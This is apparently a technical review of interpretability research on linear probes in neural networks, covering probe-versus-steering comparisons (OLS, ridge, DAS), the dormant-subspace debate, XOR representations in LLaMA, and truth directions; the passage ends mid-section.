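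In Mess3, the belief is almost the same as the network's answer. The ideal probability of each letter is 0.114 plus 0.659 times the belief in that letter's state. A network that predicts well must therefore have the belief in its last layer in some form, just as a network that solves XOR must have XOR there. The linear form is the only part not guaranteed, because the network exponentiates its scores to get probabilities.

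Shai and colleagues found stronger evidence with a second process, which repeats two random bits followed by their XOR. An observer can hold 36 different beliefs about the state of this process, many of which imply the same probabilities for the next bit. A regression could recover these beliefs from all the layers together, but not from any single layer. Distances between the recovered beliefs closely matched distances between the true beliefs (R² = 0.95), but only loosely matched differences in next-bit predictions (R² = 0.31). The network had therefore kept distinctions that it did not need for its next prediction but might need later. The task does not require the beliefs to be represented linearly, since a hand-built transformer solves it without doing so.

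Shai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether the network uses these representations to update its beliefs.

### Three ways to choose a direction

*Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) compares three methods of finding the belief in the last layer of the trained Mess3 transformer. The comparison uses all 9,840 strings of one to eight letters, each weighted by its probability.

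Ordinary least squares (OLS) finds the probe weights that minimize the total squared error. Ridge regression adds a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared weights to that error. Neither method uses the network's output.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) chooses directions by the effect of editing them. Each edit is an interchange intervention, also called activation patching. The experimenter runs the network on a base input and a source input, copies part of the source's hidden state into the base run, and observes the output. If v is a vector of length 1, copying the part along v adds

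(v·a_source − v·a_base) v

to the base state a_base. DAS starts from random directions and adjusts them by gradient descent until the outputs after such copies are as close as possible to the desired ones. For Mess3, it learned two directions, enough to span a triangle, and the desired output was the ideal prediction for the source string.

Emneby and colleagues then steered the network from three starting states, one near each corner of the triangle, towards 496 target beliefs. To steer with a probe, they made the smallest edit that changed its reading by the required amount. The intervention loss measures how far the resulting prediction is from the ideal prediction for the target belief. The probe loss is the squared error in decoding the belief. Each method yields a plane, so the angle in the table is the larger of the two angles between that plane and the one DAS found.

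| Method | Probe loss | Intervention loss | Variance along its directions | Angle to DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLS | 0.000095 | 0.214 | 0.000000012 | 89.8° |
| Ridge, λ = 0.1 | 0.0040 | 0.00195 | 5.1 | 28.9° |
| DAS | 0.0032 | 0.00188 | 9.7 | 0° |

The OLS probe decoded the belief about 40 times as accurately as the ridge probe, but steering with the OLS probe barely changed the output. Its plane was almost at right angles to the one DAS found. Testing on new strings would not have exposed the problem, because OLS still had a loss of 0.00043 on a held-out fifth of the strings, against 0.0049 for ridge.

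Edits with ridge and DAS moved the output nearly as far as they should have, so the network did use the belief. The other edits failed because the best decoder gave the wrong direction to edit along.

The layer's position helps to explain these numbers. Little more than the unembedding follows it, and the probabilities depend only on the differences between the three letter scores. Two of the 64 directions should therefore account for nearly all the influence on the output, with the other 62 almost output-null. DAS probably found those two. Exponentiation makes the belief a curved function of the scores, so a linear map from two directions can't recover it exactly. That would explain why ridge and DAS recovered visibly distorted triangles, while OLS could use other directions to straighten them.

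### Why an unregularised probe favours quiet directions

The explanation that Emneby and colleagues give begins with the principal components of the hidden states. Coordinates along different components are uncorrelated, so the probe's error splits into a separate problem for each one. Let z_j be the coordinate of example j along one component and f_j its target value, both with their averages subtracted. The probe's weight w on that component minimises

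Σ(wz_j − f_j)² + λw².

Setting the derivative to zero gives wΣz_j² − Σz_jf_j + λw = 0. Solving for w and dividing top and bottom by the number of examples, n, gives

w = covariance / (variance + λ/n),

where the covariance is between the coordinate and the target. For OLS, λ is zero.

Even if the component is unrelated to the target, their covariance in a finite sample will not be exactly zero. Its typical size is σ_zσ_f/√n, where σ_z and σ_f are the standard deviations of the coordinate and the target. OLS divides this by σ_z², which gives a weight of about σ_f/(σ_z√n). OLS therefore gives more weight to an irrelevant component when the hidden states vary less along it.

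This invented case uses 1,000 examples, a target with variance 1, and a layer of two uncorrelated neurons, one with high variance and one with low variance. The network uses only the high-variance neuron. The low-variance neuron's covariance with the target is typical of chance.

| Neuron | Variance | Covariance with target | Weight with λ = 0 | Weight with λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loud, used | 4 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.39 |
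| Quiet, unused | 0.0001 | 0.00032 | 3.2 | 0.0032 |

Under OLS, the quiet neuron has 98% of the squared weight, but including it raises R² only from 0.640 to 0.641. Ridge reduces its weight a thousandfold and hardly changes the other neuron's.

A probe's weights also determine the smallest edit that raises its reading by 1, which is the weight vector divided by its squared length. For OLS, this edit adds 0.04 to the loud neuron and 0.31 to the quiet one, which is 31 of the quiet neuron's standard deviations. For ridge, it adds 2.56 to the loud neuron and 0.02 to the quiet one. Each edit raises its own probe's reading by 1, but the ridge edit changes the output about 67 times as much.

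As λ grows, the ridge weights become proportional to each neuron's covariance with the target, so even a high-variance neuron gets no weight if it is uncorrelated with the target. For a yes/no variable, the probe's direction approaches the line between the two class averages.

Chance covariance can't be the cause in Mess3, because the data include every string up to eight letters. Emneby and colleagues don't identify the source of the covariance. They report that a single component with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸ held 91.5% of the OLS probe's squared weight. A variance that small looks like rounding error. Layer normalisation, a rescaling step before the unembedding, subtracts the average activation, which removes all variation along one direction. This component may lie along that direction. If so, the most extreme part of the Mess3 result comes from including a direction that should contain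 no information.

### Birth years in Llama-2-7B

The second test used Llama-2-7B, a language model with a 4,096-dimensional residual stream. Emneby and colleagues gave it 8,000 prompts that named a person born between 1900 and 1999 and ended with "was born in 19", so that the next digit would give the decade. They fitted probes to predict the true birth year from the hidden state at layer 8, at the last token of the name.

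To test a direction, they copied the activation's component along it from one person (the source) to another (the base). If the base was born in the 1920s and the source in the 1980s, the predicted decade digit should move from 2 towards 8. They measured the prediction by averaging the ten digits, weighted by the model's probabilities. The intervention loss is the squared difference between this average and the source's decade digit. The probe loss is calculated with birth years scaled to a variance of 1.

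| Method | Probe loss | Intervention loss | Variance along its direction | Angle to DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLS | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 | 84.7° |
| Ridge, λ = 10,000 | 0.25 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 26.3° |
| DAS | 0.69 | 6.4 | 8.3 | 0° |

The OLS direction gave an intervention loss of 13.7, the same as making no edit, so it had no useful effect. Ridge and DAS roughly halved the loss. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions are usually within 2° of a right angle, so an angle of 26.3° is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

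The edits gave only partial control. The square roots of the losses give typical errors of 3.7 decades without an effective edit, 2.7 with ridge and 2.5 with DAS. Copying the whole hidden state would show how much of the remaining error any single direction could have removed.

Sampling noise is a good explanation for why OLS failed here. A regression with 4,096 weights and 8,000 examples would explain about half the variance of random labels. For 3,976 of the 4,096 components, the covariance with birth year was within three standard errors of zero. When Emneby and colleagues held out a fifth of the prompts, the OLS loss rose from 0.05 on the fitted prompts to 0.38 on the held-out ones, while the ridge loss rose only from 0.27 to 0.28. An ordinary test on new data would therefore have caught the problem in Llama, but not in Mess3.

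They also tested whether the OLS probe's heaviest components might work in combination, even if each had no effect alone. They used DAS to search for an effective direction within the 100 heaviest components in Llama, and within seven in Mess3 that held over 99.9% of the squared weight, but found none in either case.

The table uses the ridge penalty with the lowest intervention loss of about a dozen tried. This choice favours ridge slightly, but each candidate direction came from decoding alone, so selection can't explain how close one of them is to DAS. High variance can't explain it either, because the chosen ridge direction has little overlap with the model's top principal component, which has about 6,700 times as much variance.

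Emneby and colleagues recommend choosing the penalty λ by intervention loss. Kutluozen and colleagues instead tuned it for decoding, which is reasonable when the aim is to compare how much information two networks contain. But the penalty that decodes best may be too small for finding a direction to edit.

The theory explains why OLS fails but doesn't guarantee that ridge will succeed. A direction can have high variance and a genuine covariance with a variable that the network doesn't use, as happens with x2 in the four-point network. The experiments also cover only one language model and only continuous targets, while most probes used in practice are logistic.

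### An edit that works through a dormant neuron

An edit can also succeed in a misleading way. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives an example with three hidden neurons and no activation function. For an input x, the hidden state (h1, h2, h3) is (x, 0, x) and the output is 2h2 + h3, which equals x. The first neuron varies with the input but has a readout weight of 0. The second has a readout weight of 2 but is always zero, so the paper calls it dormant. Only the third carries the input to the output.

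| Run | Hidden state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Input 5 | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Input 1, with h3 copied from input 5 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Input 1, with the part along (1, 1, 0) copied from input 5 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The last edit has exactly the right effect without changing h3. The difference in h1 determines the size of the edit, but half of the edit is applied to h2, which can change the output. If we think of h3 as a direct connection from input to output, the other two neurons form a hidden layer that contributes nothing to the output on any real input, but editing that layer can still set the output to any value.

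Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, on the task of predicting which of two named people receives something. They used DAS to find a direction for the order of the names, first in the hidden neurons of one layer's feedforward block (MLP) and then in the residual stream after that layer. They measured how much each edit reduced the model's log-odds preference for the correct name. A reduction of more than 100% means the edit reverses the average preference.

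| What they copied | MLP neurons | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Whole state | −8% | 124% |
| DAS direction | 47% | 141% |

Copying all the MLP's neurons moved the output slightly the wrong way, but copying one direction within them moved it 47% of the way to a tie. When Makelov and colleagues removed the part of this direction that the next weight matrix maps to zero, the effect fell to 14%. A similar step in the residual stream reduced the effect only from 141% to 128%. They conclude that the MLP direction activates a normally dormant path and that the residual direction represents the order of the names.

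In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They apply the same removal step to h3 in the small example, which everyone agrees carries the signal. Removing what the readout ignores changes the direction (0, 0, 1) to (0, 0.4, 0.2), and copying along it moves the output from 1 to only 1.8, instead of 5. The test therefore rejects a direction that it should accept.

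This calculation leaves the remaining vector shorter than length 1. By the same method, the misleading direction reaches 2.6, which is better than h3. If we rescale the remaining vectors to length 1, both become the readout direction, and the output reaches 5 in each case. With or without rescaling, the test can't distinguish the good direction from the bad one in this example. Makelov and colleagues note that the distinction is artificial here, because rotating the axes of the hidden layer would give the misleading direction the role of h3. They argue that in GPT-2 any such rotation would mix activations from separate components.

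Wu and colleagues also object to the measure of success. If an edit moves the correct name's probability from 50.5% to 50.25%, the preference falls by about half but the answer stays the same. The MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4% of cases, while the residual direction changed it in about 70%. Wu and colleagues regard 4% as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues argue that a partial effect still matters, because three components with an effect that large could together reverse the answer.

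The comparison with the whole layer seems more informative than this dispute over terms. Copying the whole layer has no such effect, so the 47%, whatever we call it, isn't the layer's normal contribution.

### When a part moves the output more than the whole

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) generalize that comparison in *Whose Effect Is It?*. They prove that if we divide a hidden state into perpendicular parts, the effects of copying each part add up to the effect of copying the whole, apart from terms that vanish for small changes. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the other parts together move the output in the opposite direction.

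The network in the three-neuron example is linear, so the effects of the parts add up exactly to the effect of the whole. Copying everything from input 5 into input 1 raises the output by 4. The parts along (1, 1, 0), (1, −1, 0) and h3 change it by 4, −4 and 4. The edit along (1, 1, 0) succeeds because it omits the part along (1, −1, 0), which normally cancels its effect. Copying only the part along a different direction, roughly (0.44, 0.55, 0.71), raises the output by 8.3, more than twice the effect of copying the whole state. A method that favors larger effects will tend to find such directions.

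DAS often rewards larger effects because its usual training objective, cross-entropy, keeps improving as the desired answer becomes more probable. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested DAS on movie reviews with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model. In the last hidden state, the direction that DAS learned moved the log-odds three times as far as changing the whole input did. Most of the excess disappeared when they replaced cross-entropy with a squared error whose target was the effect of changing the whole input, and this held across fourteen models. Inside the network, DAS with cross-entropy also had effects at places where copying the whole state had no significant effect.

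Emneby and colleagues trained DAS with a squared error, so overshooting the target did not reduce the loss. But the target was the correct answer, not the answer the network would give after the whole state was copied. The two should be close for Mess3, where the network predicts well, but they may differ for birth years, because the model doesn't get every person's decade right.

They also tried to limit the risk of activating dormant paths. In Mess3, they steered only towards beliefs inside the triangle, and in Llama they copied only values that the source actually had. But copying real values doesn't remove the risk. In the three-neuron example, the value copied along (1, 1, 0) is also real, yet no input can produce the resulting state (3, 2, 1).

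All these edits follow straight directions. Sutter and colleagues showed that passing an intervention test means little if researchers can first transform the hidden state with any invertible map. In one experiment, they used a network that judges whether two pairs of items match, meaning that the items are equal within both pairs or unequal within both. With linear maps, interventions on the equality of each pair worked in the early layers but much less well in the third. With a flexible map, they worked almost perfectly in every layer, so researchers could no longer use the results to tell where the network computes the equalities. With the most flexible map, interventions also produced the predicted output more than 80% of the time in a network with random weights.

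The flexible maps failed in one case, reaching about 50% accuracy for an algorithm that first copies one of the items. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of the map they trained.

### Task progress in a robot policy

Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, studied π0.5, a model that controls a robot arm from camera images, joint positions and a written instruction. They wanted to know whether it represents the fraction of a task that remains. They distinguish three claims:

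- A variable is weakly decodable if a linear probe predicts it on new data of the same kind as the training data.
- It is strongly decodable if the same probe also responds correctly when the experimenters change the inputs that the variable depends on.
- It is steerable if editing the hidden state along the probe's direction makes the model act as it would if the variable really had the new value.

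Progress was weakly decodable in simulated tasks, with an R² of 0.95 at the first layer of the language model inside π0.5. But when the experimenters changed "put the pear onto the plate" to "put the apple onto the plate" and kept the images the same, the probe's reading hardly changed. The reading seemed to depend only on the camera images.

They then trained a new probe at layer 10 on data that included examples with changed instructions, each labelled as no progress. This probe responded to the changes, but its R² on normal examples was only 0.33. The label is a rough substitute, since nobody can observe progress on a task the robot isn't attempting. The probe may have learned to detect a mismatch between the instruction and the scene, which is easier than measuring progress on the new task.

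The policy also did not respond to such changes. When Bhardwaj and colleagues replaced the name of the target fruit, the robot still reached for the original fruit in all ten trials. In this respect, the first probe matches the policy's behaviour better than the second, which is sensitive to the instruction. A probe can pass the test for strong decodability by tracking information that has little effect on what the network does.

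The low score of the control probe, which was trained on raw observations, is weak evidence that the images contain no linear signal. On new episodes of one task, this probe had an R² of −2,628, while a probe on the hidden state reached 0.81. A score as low as −2,628 means the predictions were wildly wrong, which suggests that the control probe had overfitted its 50 training episodes.

To test steering, Bhardwaj and colleagues shifted the first-layer probe's reading by 0.2. Probes in later layers showed no change, and the robot's actions did not become more like those from a later stage of the task. They conclude that progress is not steerable, but acknowledge that they tried only one direction, at one layer, with one size of edit.

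Decoding was still useful for monitoring, which requires only that the decoded progress stall when the robot does. An alarm that sounded when the decoded progress fell behind schedule distinguished normal runs from runs with corrupted images, with an AUC of 0.96. The better of two detectors trained on labelled failures scored 0.89 on kinds of corruption absent from its training data.

The steering result is weaker evidence that the policy doesn't use progress. The edit was again the smallest that changes the probe's reading, and training put no penalty on the probe's weights. The probe could therefore have pointed along a quiet direction, as OLS did in Mess3. However, stopping gradient descent after a limited number of steps also tends to keep weights small. Repeating the test with a range of penalties would help show whether the policy ignores progress or only the direction this probe found.

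## Unneeded XORs in a large language model

In the small networks, XOR was linearly separable either because the task required it or because a layer had more neurons than it needed. A large language model computes many features, and nobody has a full list of them, so it is harder to tell whether a separable XOR has any purpose. In January 2024, Sam Marks disagreed with Rohin Shah's claim that language models encode XORs they have no apparent reason to compute. Marks ran experiments that he expected to disprove the claim, but concluded from them that it was correct.

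### The disagreement

Suppose a layer encodes two yes/no features, a and b, along perpendicular directions. The four combinations form the corners of a square, so a straight line can separate the true cases from the false ones for AND and OR, but not for XOR. To make XOR linearly separable, the model has to move the corners out of the plane, which uses weights and an extra dimension. Marks therefore expected models to do this only for useful XORs.

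Shah's reason for expecting XORs was that the third direction makes every function of a and b linear. With features written as 0 or 1,

a AND b = (a + b − (a XOR b)) / 2

a OR b = (a + b + (a XOR b)) / 2

so a later layer can read whichever function it needs.

The question came from experiments at Google DeepMind on contrast-consistent search (CCS), which looks for a truth direction without labels. CCS compares two versions of each input that give opposite answers, such as "yes" and "no". It first subtracts the average of each version, which removes the direction for the answer word. When the DeepMind team randomly added "banana" or "shed" to the inputs, CCS could find a probe for the XOR of the answer word and the added word. Shah thought the model encoded that XOR linearly and guessed that XORs were common in neural networks. Marks tested a broader claim, which Shah had not made, that models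 encode XORs of arbitrary pairs of features.

The strongest form of the broader claim can't be true of a large model. If a model encodes the XOR of every pair of features it encodes, it must also encode the XOR of that XOR with a third feature, and so on. The number of XORs then roughly doubles with each new feature. One commenter used a theorem by Forster to show that separating all the XORs of n features takes at least about 2^(n/2) dimensions, if every combination of the features can occur. A layer with 5,120 dimensions could therefore separate all the XORs of at most 24 features. The experiments support the weaker claim about pairs alone.

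### Alice, Bob and the word "not"

Marks used LLaMA-2-13B, a language model from Meta, and two sets of about 1,500 statements each. Each statement in the first set says that a city is in a particular country, and the second set contains the negations. He put "Alice:" in front of half the statements and their negations, and "Bob:" in front of the rest.

| Speaker | Statement | Contains "not" | True | Alice XOR "not" | "Not" XOR true |
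|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob | The city of Calgary is in Canada. | no | yes | no | yes |
| Alice | The city of Tijuana is in the United Arab Emirates. | no | no | yes | no |
| Bob | The city of Chicago is not in the United States. | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Alice | The city of Oslo is not in Venezuela. | yes | yes | no | no |

The last two columns show different kinds of XOR. "Not" XOR true is "yes" exactly when the city is in the country named, a fact the model needs to judge the statement. Alice XOR "not" doesn't correspond to any such fact, so it is the better test of whether the model encodes XORs it doesn't need.

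Marks fitted logistic regressions to the residual stream at layer 14, at the final full stop, using 80% of each set for training. This gave about 2,400 training statements in 5,120 dimensions. By Cover's count, a hyperplane can fit any labelling of so few points, so only the score on the held-out 20% is informative.

A probe that uses only the speaker and the word "not" can still score 75% on their XOR by computing OR, if the four combinations are equally common. Marks's probes were perfect or nearly perfect on held-out statements for every XOR he tried, including Alice XOR "not". He got similar results when he put the name at the end of the statement, and when he replaced the statements with random text followed by "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed".

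In a further test, he centred the hidden states of the negated statements and the other statements separately, by subtracting each set's average. A linear probe could then no longer detect "not", but probes for Alice XOR "not" still worked. This is stronger evidence than the first result. If replacing "Bob" with "Alice" moved the hidden state by the same vector in both sets, the Alice statements would have the same average in both centred sets, and so would the Bob statements. A probe that relied on those averages would do no better than chance on the XOR, so the baseline falls from 75% to 50%. The probes' success suggests that the shift from Bob to Alice depends on whether the statement contains "not".

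### The shuffled network and a flaw in the split

To find out whether the architecture alone produces XORs, Marks shuffled the weights within each of the model's parameter matrices and repeated the test. This destroys what the model learned but keeps the distribution of the weights. Probes could still identify the speaker and the word "not", which is unsurprising because the token "Alice" still always has the same embedding. They could not identify true statements, and the probe for Alice XOR "not" did not exceed 75% accuracy.

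Some of the shuffled network's scores were well below 50%, which shouldn't happen if the training and test data are independent. A reader's question led Marks to the cause. Suppose ten statements mention India, five true and five false. If the training set contains all five true ones and three false ones, the two held-out statements are both false, and a probe that has learned to associate India with truth gets both wrong.

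Pairing statements with their negations could have the same effect. A statement and its negation name the same city and speaker but have opposite values for both truth and Alice XOR "not". If one is in the training set and the other is held out, a probe that has memorised the city gives the wrong answer for the held-out one.

Both effects lower the scores, so they can't explain why the XOR probes did so well on the trained model. But they may have made the shuffled network look worse than it was, which would exaggerate the difference training makes.

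Marks then repeated the comparison on 10,000 inputs. Each consisted of random text, either the most likely next token or the hundredth most likely, "true" or "false", and "banana" or "shed". He saw this mainly as a check that the scores far below 50% disappear with more data. He was surprised by a low score for "true" versus "false", and attributed it to the probe reading the hidden state one token later. That score probably came from the shuffled network. If so, the rerun is a poor test of whether shuffled weights produce XORs, because one of the two features was barely available to combine. Marks said that a better test would use features that don't depend on single tokens.

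One researcher had less success finding XORs after putting the same two names in front of 100,000 Amazon reviews and probing a different, unpublished model. Probes for the speaker and for the review's sentiment scored above 90%, but probes for their XOR scored at most 75% at any layer, no better than predicting OR. The researcher called the result preliminary. Marks's statements were short and almost identical in form, and another commenter suggested that the XORs might not appear in longer, more varied text, which would explain the difference.

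In a test on Pythia-70m, a much smaller language model, accuracy exceeded 75% only in the last layer and only at training step 16,000. One success in a search over layers and training steps is weak evidence, so the best evidence for unneeded XORs comes from one model tested on simple, uniform inputs.

### Why a model might encode them

The simplest explanation is that any network with enough random nonlinear layers makes XORs separable. A random layer of eight ReLU neurons did so 98% of the time when it had only two inputs. The shuffled LLaMA is evidence against this explanation, but a commenter's simulation had mixed results. The commenter passed lists of random +1s and −1s through ten random ReLU layers with skip connections, which add each layer's input to its output as in a transformer. Probes could recover XORs of the inputs if the list contained many copies of a shorter list, but not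 if each value appeared once.

A counting argument helps explain this. Suppose 1,000 independent inputs pass through layers to a final state of 1,000 activations. There are 499,500 pairs of inputs, and the XORs of different pairs are uncorrelated. The R² values of linear regressions from 1,000 activations to uncorrelated targets can't add up to more than 1,000, so the average R² for the XORs is at most about 0.002. If the inputs are instead 50 copies each of 20 independent inputs, there are only 190 distinct pairs, and the limit no longer rules out an R² of 1 for every XOR. On this account, XORs should be easy to find for features that a model stores redundantly and hard to find for the rest. The commenter thought that transformers often store features redundantly, but perhaps not enough to explain Marks's results.

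Another proposal is that the model computes each feature slightly differently when another is present. In a transformer, attention heads copy information from earlier tokens, and each head has a fixed amount of attention to divide among them. If one head helps copy both "Alice" and "not", it will copy less of each when both are present. Even a small such effect can make XOR separable. In this invented example, the third activation is nonzero only if both features are on.

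| a | b | Hidden state | h1 + h2 − 40h3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | (1, 0, 0) | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | (0, 1, 0) | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | (1, 1, 0.05) | 0 |

A plane separates XOR perfectly, but the margin is only about 0.0125, compared with 0.5 for a. So if interference is the cause, XORs should have small margins. They should also appear in small networks that compute many features in superposition, even if the experimenters build the weights by hand and include nothing to compute XORs. The centring test gave the result this explanation predicts, but any other way of encoding the XOR would produce the same result.

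Marks gave most weight to a third explanation, in which the model computes other, useful features that happen to be related to a AND b. For example, a model might have a feature for Michael Jordan that is on when the first name is Michael and the last is Jordan. If f is this feature, a + b − 2f is the XOR. No useful feature corresponds exactly to "Alice" AND "not", but many features might each be slightly correlated with it, and a probe could combine them. This fits the failure in the shuffled network, which computes nothing useful. Marks still found it surprising that weak correlations could add up to nearly perfect accuracy.

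XORs might also be useful in themselves. At an early layer, a transformer has done little of the processing that determines which combinations of features matter for the next word, so it may have learned to compute many combinations and let later layers select from them. The commenter who proposed this predicted that XORs without a clear use would disappear in models with almost perfect predictions and in models trained to be sparse. Removing XORs should also make a model worse at learning from examples in its prompt, but nobody in the discussion reported using this to test whether models use them.

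Shah suggested, more narrowly, that a model that has to deal with the word "not" might routinely combine it with whatever other features are present, then use only some of the results. Marks thought this sensible for Alice XOR "not", but it doesn't cover the XOR of "true" and "banana". Shah replied that some XORs are useful and the rest are incidental.

Probing every layer would help to choose between these explanations. If models compute combinations early for later use, XORs of single words should be separable in the first few layers. Another commenter instead expected XOR probes to do worse in layers before layer 14, because the model would have had less time to build a general-purpose representation. Marks reported results only for layer 14. The only success in the Pythia result was in the last layer, which slightly favours the second view.

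### A probe trained where b never varies

If models encode XORs as strongly as other features, linear probes should often fail on new data. Suppose we train a probe to detect feature a, using only inputs where feature b is off. On those inputs, a XOR b equals a, so the probe learns to use both. When b is on, a XOR b has the opposite value to a, so the two push the probe's output in opposite directions.

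The outcome depends on how far each feature moves the hidden state. Suppose a, b and their XOR move the state in perpendicular directions, and the XOR moves it r times as far as a does. A probe that points from the average "no" state to the average "yes" state then gives the readings below, scaled so that the training states read 0 and 1 and the threshold is 0.5.

| r | Reading with a off, b on | Reading with a on, b on | Accuracy when b is on |
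|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.94 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 100% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | chance |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0% |

Marks made the argument for r = 1. The argument would apply to any feature that is constant in the training data, so a probe for truth trained only on geography might fail on every other subject. To prevent this, researchers would have to vary every feature the model encodes, which is impossible without a list of them. But probes often work on new kinds of data, which was the main reason Marks had doubted that models encode arbitrary XORs.

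Shah replied that basic features such as a and b are more salient than their XORs, meaning that hidden states vary more along their directions. The table supports him, since without noise the probe classifies every state correctly as long as r is below 1, although the gap between its readings narrows. Noise would cause some errors, so Marks was also right that even weak XORs make probes somewhat less reliable. Shah's view also explains the behaviour of CCS, because subtracting the average of each version removes the basic direction and leaves only the XOR, which is the case where r is very large.

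Marks's own plots fit this reply. "Not" appeared along the first principal component of the hidden states and the speaker along the third, while their XOR appeared only from about the seventh. One reader doubted that the difference in variance was large enough to explain why probes generalise. In the table, though, an XOR with a quarter of a's variance (r = 0.5) already gives readings of 0.2 and 0.8.

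It is less clear why basic features should be more salient. Shah argued that a model gives basic features larger weights because they are more useful to it, while incidental XORs are weak and XORs of XORs are weaker still. Marks pointed out that some XORs are themselves important. For example, the truth of a statement about which country a city is in is the XOR of whether the city is in the named country and whether the statement contains "not". A model would have to make the important XORs strong and the others weak. This doesn't seem to require a special mechanism, since ordinary training strengthens whatever reduces the loss.

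Newgas gives a more concrete reason, based on the four classes of neurons in the network trained to compute ANDs. The readout for a single input gives these classes weights of 4, −4, 8/3 and −8/3, whose squares sum to 46. The readout for XOR gives them weights of 20/3, 20/3, −40/3 and 0, whose squares sum to 267. A probe trained with a penalty on large weights will therefore tend to favour the basic feature.

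We can check this by fitting the probe with the smallest weights to the states where the second input is off, using one neuron from each class. The probe outputs 0 and 1 on these two training states. When the second input is on, it outputs 0.1 with the first input off and 0.8 with the first input on, so a threshold of 0.5 still separates them. With the proportions of neurons that training typically produced, these outputs become 0.48 and 1.35, which are still on the correct sides of the threshold, although 0.48 is very close to it.

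### Which XORs make probes fail

Marks also tested this kind of transfer directly in LLaMA. A probe for truth trained only on Alice's statements worked well on Bob's, but one trained only on statements without "not" worked less well on statements with it. The model needs the XOR of truth and negation but has no obvious use for the XOR of truth and speaker, so this is what we would expect if useful XORs are strong and incidental ones are weak.

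Later work on negation allows a more exact comparison. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, describe the hidden state of a statement as

average for its topic + τ t_G + τp t_P,

where τ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The vector t_G is a general truth direction. The vector t_P points towards truth for affirmative statements and towards falsehood for negated ones, so it is the direction for truth XOR negation. In LLaMA3-8B at layer 12, Bürger and colleagues found that t_G separated true from false statements of both kinds. A probe trained only on affirmative statements learned a mixture of t_G and t_P, and true and false negated statements did not separate along it.

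Their formula implies when such a probe will fail. Going from false to true moves the state by 2(t_G + t_P) for affirmative statements and by 2(t_G − t_P) for negated ones. If the probe points along t_G + t_P, its reading on negated statements changes in proportion to

(t_G + t_P)·(t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|².

The probe should therefore work if t_G is longer, give reversed answers if t_P is longer, and fail to separate the statements if the lengths are equal.

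Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found all three cases, at least approximately, in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At layer 7, t_P accounted for about 38% of the variance related to truth and t_G for about 10%. In layers 4 to 10, probes trained on affirmative statements had an AUC of about 0 on negated ones, so they ranked nearly every false statement above every true one. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues studied in a closely related model, each direction accounted for about 33%. In the middle layers, t_G accounted for more of the variance than t_P, and the same kind of probe generalised well.

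Poulis and colleagues conclude that the early probes mainly capture sentence polarity, a surface feature. This seems slightly off, because a direction for polarity alone would not separate true from false affirmative statements, and these probes do so almost perfectly. For statements about cities, t_P corresponds to whether the city is in the country named. The early layers may have computed this but not yet applied the "not". If so, the XOR that makes the probe fail is a step towards the answer, and the failure isn't evidence that unneeded XORs also make probes fail.

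The extent of the problem may also vary between models. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) tests the hypothesis that transfer to negated statements depends more on the language model than on the type of probe. It covers six topics and models from Llama-2-7B to Llama-3.1-70B, including the 13-billion-parameter model that Marks used. Poulis and colleagues say its results show strong generalisation across simple logical changes such as negation. The layer matters too, since in their own experiments the same model gave reversed answers at one depth and correct ones at another.

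## Truth directions in a toy transformer and in language models

Marks studied a large model and could only guess why it represented XORs. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) explains why true and false statements become linearly separable in a small transformer, then tests some of the consequences in pretrained language models.

### Why a truth signal helps prediction

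Each training example has four tokens: a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute, such as "France Paris Italy Rome". Every subject has one correct attribute. With probability ρ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. The truth of the first statement therefore predicts the truth of the second, even though they are about different subjects.

Suppose the network has memorised the facts. If it ignores whether the first statement was true, the best it can do is give the correct second attribute a probability of about ρ. If it takes this into account, it can be certain of the correct attribute after a true statement and spread its prediction evenly after a false one. With many possible attributes, the average saving in prediction loss approaches

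H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ) bits.

This is 1 bit when half the examples are true, 0.72 bits when 80% are, and 0.08 bits when 99% are.

Ravfogel and colleagues propose that ordinary text offers the same incentive because false statements tend to occur together. Their evidence comes from news articles in which annotators marked events as certainly true or certainly false. About 2.1% of the events were certainly false, but if one event in an article was false, another had about a 4.3% chance of being false too. In this kind of annotation, however, a false event is usually one that the text says did not happen. "The minister did not resign" contains such an event and can still be a true sentence. The figures are therefore evidence that denied events cluster, and only indirect evidence that false statements do. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026)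 considers a similar explanation for a direction that separates grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, but does not test it.

### How normalisation creates a dividing line

The simplest version of the network has one layer and learns only one matrix, W. Each token and each position has its own coordinate, and other coordinates hold the scores for the next token. At each step, the network averages the vectors for all the tokens and positions so far, multiplies the average by W, and adds the result to the vector for the current token and position. It then divides the sum by its length, which is a basic form of layer normalisation.

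After training, W maps a subject to the score for its correct attribute minus the subject's own coordinate, and maps an attribute to the coordinate of the subject it belongs to minus the attribute's own score. If the statement is true, these contributions cancel.

The table shows the state at the first attribute, assuming all these weights have size 1 and W's contributions from the positions cancel.

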